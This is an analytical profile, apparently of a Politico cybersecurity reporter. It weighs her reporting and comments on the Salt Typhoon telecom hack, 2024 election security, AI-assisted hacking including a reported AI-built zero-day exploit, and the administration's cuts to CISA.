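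The government had known the networks were weak. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA warned that someone could easily compromise them "from anywhere in the world", according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for its release, said publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks by requiring security standards for phone companies.

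Wyden's case is plausible but hard to prove. One weakness identified in the report was SS7, an old system phone networks use to route calls and texts to one another. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in that way, though one said the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance. They got in partly through routers whose owners had not installed security updates, and through a powerful management account that lacked multi-factor authentication. Mandatory standards might well have covered both. It is less clear that Congress would have passed them in two years, given the phone companies' likely objections.

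The public never got the full investigation promised in Gedeon's issue. On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security abolished the department's advisory boards, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had not finished its work on Salt Typhoon. Miller discussed the hack, and whether Trump's team was taking it seriously, on Tech Policy Podcast's *The Cybersecurity Crisis*. She also discussed Volt Typhoon, the separate group that American officials blame for China's infrastructure hacking.

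House investigators have since found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States despite years of federal restrictions, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*. One company's network appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. That is a reason to examine the company more closely, but internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about it. An FBI official called the threat from Salt Typhoon "still very, very much ongoing", as Johnson reported for CyberScoop.

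## What has she reported and said about AI, elections and CISA?

Most of what Miller has said publicly about AI, elections and CISA comes from her interview with Forcepoint, recorded in mid-October 2024, about 19 days before the presidential election. Much of what she told the hosts was secondhand, and she usually attributed it to officials or experts.

### Elections in October 2024

Miller said Iran was much more involved in this election than in earlier ones. Iranian hackers had stolen documents from the Trump campaign, then sent some to people on Joe Biden's campaign and to journalists, including one of her colleagues. Politico broke the news of the hack in August and, like other large outlets, did not publish the documents.

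She also said that, according to the FBI, the campaign that received the material had not been very open about it at first. That was harsher than what the FBI had said publicly. In a joint statement in September, the FBI and two other agencies called the emails unsolicited and said they had no information that anyone on Biden's campaign had replied, but they did not accuse the campaign of hiding anything.

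Election offices had improved their security a great deal since 2016, but former campaign officials had told Miller that campaigns were still easy targets because they worked like startups. They formed quickly, hired young people for low pay and often let them use their own laptops. They spent their money on advertising and put security last, and staff who hadn't had a weekend off in months could easily click on a malicious email.

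Miller said this described smaller campaigns better than presidential ones. It also only partly explains the Iranian hack. That August, Microsoft reported that Iranian hackers had taken over a former adviser's email account and used it to write to a senior official on a presidential campaign. The Trump campaign connected that report to its own breach. Well-paid staff with new laptops might also open a message from a former colleague.

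She was more reassuring about the voting itself. Thousands of local offices run American elections, with different machines and procedures, so she thought it "pretty much impossible" for a country like Russia to change everyone's votes. That is true, but changing the result of a close election would take far fewer votes. In 2020, about 43,000 votes across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin separated Biden from a tie in the Electoral College. Paper is a better defense against such a narrow attack, because nearly all American votes now leave a paper record that officials can recount.

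In August 2024 Miller went to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas where people take apart voting machines still in use and find vulnerabilities every year. She pointed out that a voter dismantling a machine at a polling place would attract attention. Election workers have far better access, however. In Mesa County, Colorado, the county clerk let an outsider copy voting machine software in 2021, and a jury convicted the clerk two months before Miller's interview.

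Simple mistakes can also change a count. Miller recalled a DEF CON talk about a county where a discrepancy of about 200 votes came from how someone had folded the ballots. She may have meant Windham, New Hampshire, a town where creases through the ovals made scanners miscount votes in 2020. A recount there gave four Republican candidates for the state legislature roughly 300 more votes each.

Miller was hearing that officials worried less about hacked machines than about disinformation. One tampered machine in one county, or a false post about one, could make people doubt a whole election. When voter check-in devices break down, lines grow, and some people waiting assume a foreign government is responsible. US prosecutors had also charged people linked to Russia over a covert campaign that used American influencers, and authorities had taken down websites posing as news outlets.

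Most of the false posts she had seen that year had reached few people. A few spread widely, especially on TikTok, before anyone debunked them. She doubted that a correction would persuade everyone who had seen the original.

The election mostly matched what officials had told her. CISA said it had no evidence of malicious activity with a material impact on election infrastructure. But dozens of hoax bomb threats, many sent from Russian email domains, briefly emptied some polling places in Georgia. The threats required neither hacking skill nor a convincing fake. Miller had expected a long wait for the result, as in 2020, but the Associated Press called the race for Trump before dawn the next morning.

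### AI and hacking

In October 2024, Miller said that, from what she had heard, AI-generated fakes had done less harm than the "doomsday scenario" people expected. Microsoft had linked some AI-generated images to China, which seemed less interested in swaying the election than in exploiting divisions in American society. She still thought AI could "supercharge" disinformation and that social media companies would have to get better at spotting it.

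She also thought AI could make low-level cyberattacks easier. Many criminals do not speak English, and recipients can often recognize their emails by the bad grammar, which AI would fix. Miller described this as something for the future, but chatbots that write fluent English had been free to use for almost two years by then.

In May 2026, Google reported what may be the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), several prominent criminal groups had worked together on a bug that would let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system. Fortune (2026) reported that Google told the affected company and the police, and disrupted the operation before it did any damage.

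This went well beyond what Miller had described. Better grammar helps the least skilled criminals, but finding an unknown flaw and writing code to exploit it has usually been a job for specialists. These groups were already prominent, though, so the case is weak evidence that AI lets beginners do this. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said there were probably many more such exploits for each one his team could trace to AI. That was a sensible guess, since investigators can only count the cases where hackers leave traces of the AI they used.

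Politico's coverage of the finding, extracted in Slashdot's *Google Says Hackers Used AI To Create Zero Day Security Flaw* (2026), described the criminals as using AI to create a vulnerability. Several Slashdot readers correctly objected that hackers find vulnerabilities and create exploits. The extracts have no byline, so there is no reason to attribute the wording to Miller.

Miller also saw benefits in AI. She told Forcepoint that it could help intelligence agencies search billions of items of data much faster and perhaps spot terrorist plots. She said it could also help with cancer research.

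She was less hopeful about government. Members of Congress were constantly introducing AI bills, but she compared government to a turtle trying to keep up with the speed of light. As an example, she said both parties had agreed for years that the country needed a federal privacy law, but every year Congress failed to pass one. She thought AI legislation might stall in the same way, with everyone agreeing that there was a problem but not on what to do about it.

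### The "hurricane warning" story

Miller returned to this problem in June 2026 in *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026), written with Dana Nickel, who had taken over Morning Cybersecurity the year before. They reported that AI models had advanced faster than the laws meant to regulate them. They focused on Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which are both very good at finding software flaws and launching attacks. The companies had at first limited the models to a small group of trusted defenders, who could use them to find and fix flaws before hackers found them. China had reportedly asked Anthropic to let it try Mythos, and Anthropic had refused.

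Anthropic had just announced that it would share Mythos with about 150 more organizations in 15 countries, and it planned to offer models of that class to all its customers within weeks. Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the reporters that there was a "balance point" between limited and broad availability. Defenders need enough access to fix the most important products, but each new user increases the chance that an attacker will get hold of a model.

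The weakest part of the story is its main estimate, that the United States had at most six to 12 months before China got a comparable model. Nickel and Miller attributed this only to "recent estimates". Later in the story, Evan Peña of the security company Armadin suggested that the Chinese government was probably already getting similar results, for less money, from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which case the United States had no time left.

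In the same month, Cilluffo (2026) made a shorter estimate in *Director's note*, a newsletter column that recommended the Politico story, giving the industry three to five months before foreign adversaries were using comparable abilities at scale. Using a model at scale should take longer than getting one, so the two estimates are hard to reconcile. All five outside experts in the Politico story know the subject, but they work for organizations that sell security products or training and benefit when readers are alarmed.

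The story is more useful on what Washington was doing. President Trump had signed an executive order that week asking AI companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review before release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page draft AI bill that included a three-year ban on state AI laws. The bill was unlikely to reach Trump in that form because others objected to overriding the states, which is almost exactly what Miller had predicted in 2024.

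### CISA and the states

In October 2024 Miller called cybersecurity one of the "last bastions" of bipartisanship on Capitol Hill and said she hoped it would stay that way. She found the subject more civil than most in Washington, and said that everyone wanted to talk to her. Congress had given states almost $1 billion for election security over five or six years, and officials of both parties told her it had helped. Many local offices had lacked the money to replace computers they knew were out of date.

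Miller saw a threat to CISA in Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump term by the Heritage Foundation and other conservative groups. She told Forcepoint's hosts that it would move CISA to the Treasury Department and cut its funding and powers. The plan actually proposed moving CISA to the Department of Transportation and part of the Secret Service to Treasury. She was right that it would curtail CISA's powers, since it called for the agency to stop countering disinformation immediately and do little for elections beyond helping states check their basic security.

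Miller nevertheless expected Kamala Harris and Trump to differ less on cyber policy than on other subjects. This was too optimistic about CISA, and there were already signs of trouble. Trump had fired the agency's first director, Chris Krebs, in November 2020 after Krebs vouched for the security of the election, and House Republicans had spent much of 2023 accusing CISA of censorship.

After Trump returned to office, his administration made deep cuts to CISA. Landers (2026) reported for PBS that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce by August 2026. The FBI had also reduced its election security work, and the director of national intelligence had gutted a center that tracked foreign influence campaigns.

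Miller covered the effects on states for Politico Pro. The Center for Internet Security's *State, local officials face 'blackout' in ability to track cyber threats* (2025) links to her story about a free service that warns nearly 19,000 state and local organizations, including schools, hospitals and utilities, about hackers. When she wrote it, the service's federal funding was due to run out in less than two months. The funding ran out at the end of September, so she probably published the story in August, although the center's notice is dated October 2.

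The center runs the service, so it had an interest in the funding. Its chief executive, John Gilligan, argued in Axios' *Proposed DHS budget jeopardizes local cyber defenses* (2025) that state and local organizations were on the front lines of national defense. The administration wanted states to take more responsibility for protecting critical infrastructure. That might work for a large state with its own security team, but a small school district is unlikely to employ anyone who follows foreign hackers.

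In late September 2025, Miller published a story on how state and local officials were responding to the federal cuts. Her headline described states sending out a "bat signal" for help with cyber threats, and officials had begun to organize that help among themselves. The story includes the line "We're a little bit more on our own." On Bluesky, Miller shared another user's post that described the administration as turning its back on these officials, which doesn't necessarily mean she agrees.

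State officials from both parties continued to complain in 2026. Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, said his state had received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none this year, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. Washington's Democratic secretary of state told NOTUS that his office was trying to protect itself with far fewer resources.

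CISA responded that its support "has not wavered", according to StateScoop, which covers technology in state government. Raffensperger's count of briefings is harder to dismiss than that statement. StateScoop also described a legal problem with replacing the lost help. A separate threat-sharing center for election offices closed after losing its federal funding and its cooperative agreement with the government. Department of Homeland Security officials said nothing prohibited it from operating, but many states cannot legally accept election help from a group without such an agreement.

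Some of the bipartisanship Miller admired has therefore survived, but it did not prevent the cuts to CISA. In June 2025 Miller reported that Don Bacon, the Nebraska Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee's cyber panel, would retire from Congress. Bacon had openly opposed the cuts and the firing of General Haugh. Miller also reported that month that a Senate committee would consider Sean Plankey's nomination to lead CISA.

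A year later CISA still had only an acting director, Nick Andersen. Former officials and industry leaders feared it could no longer help utilities and banks prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).
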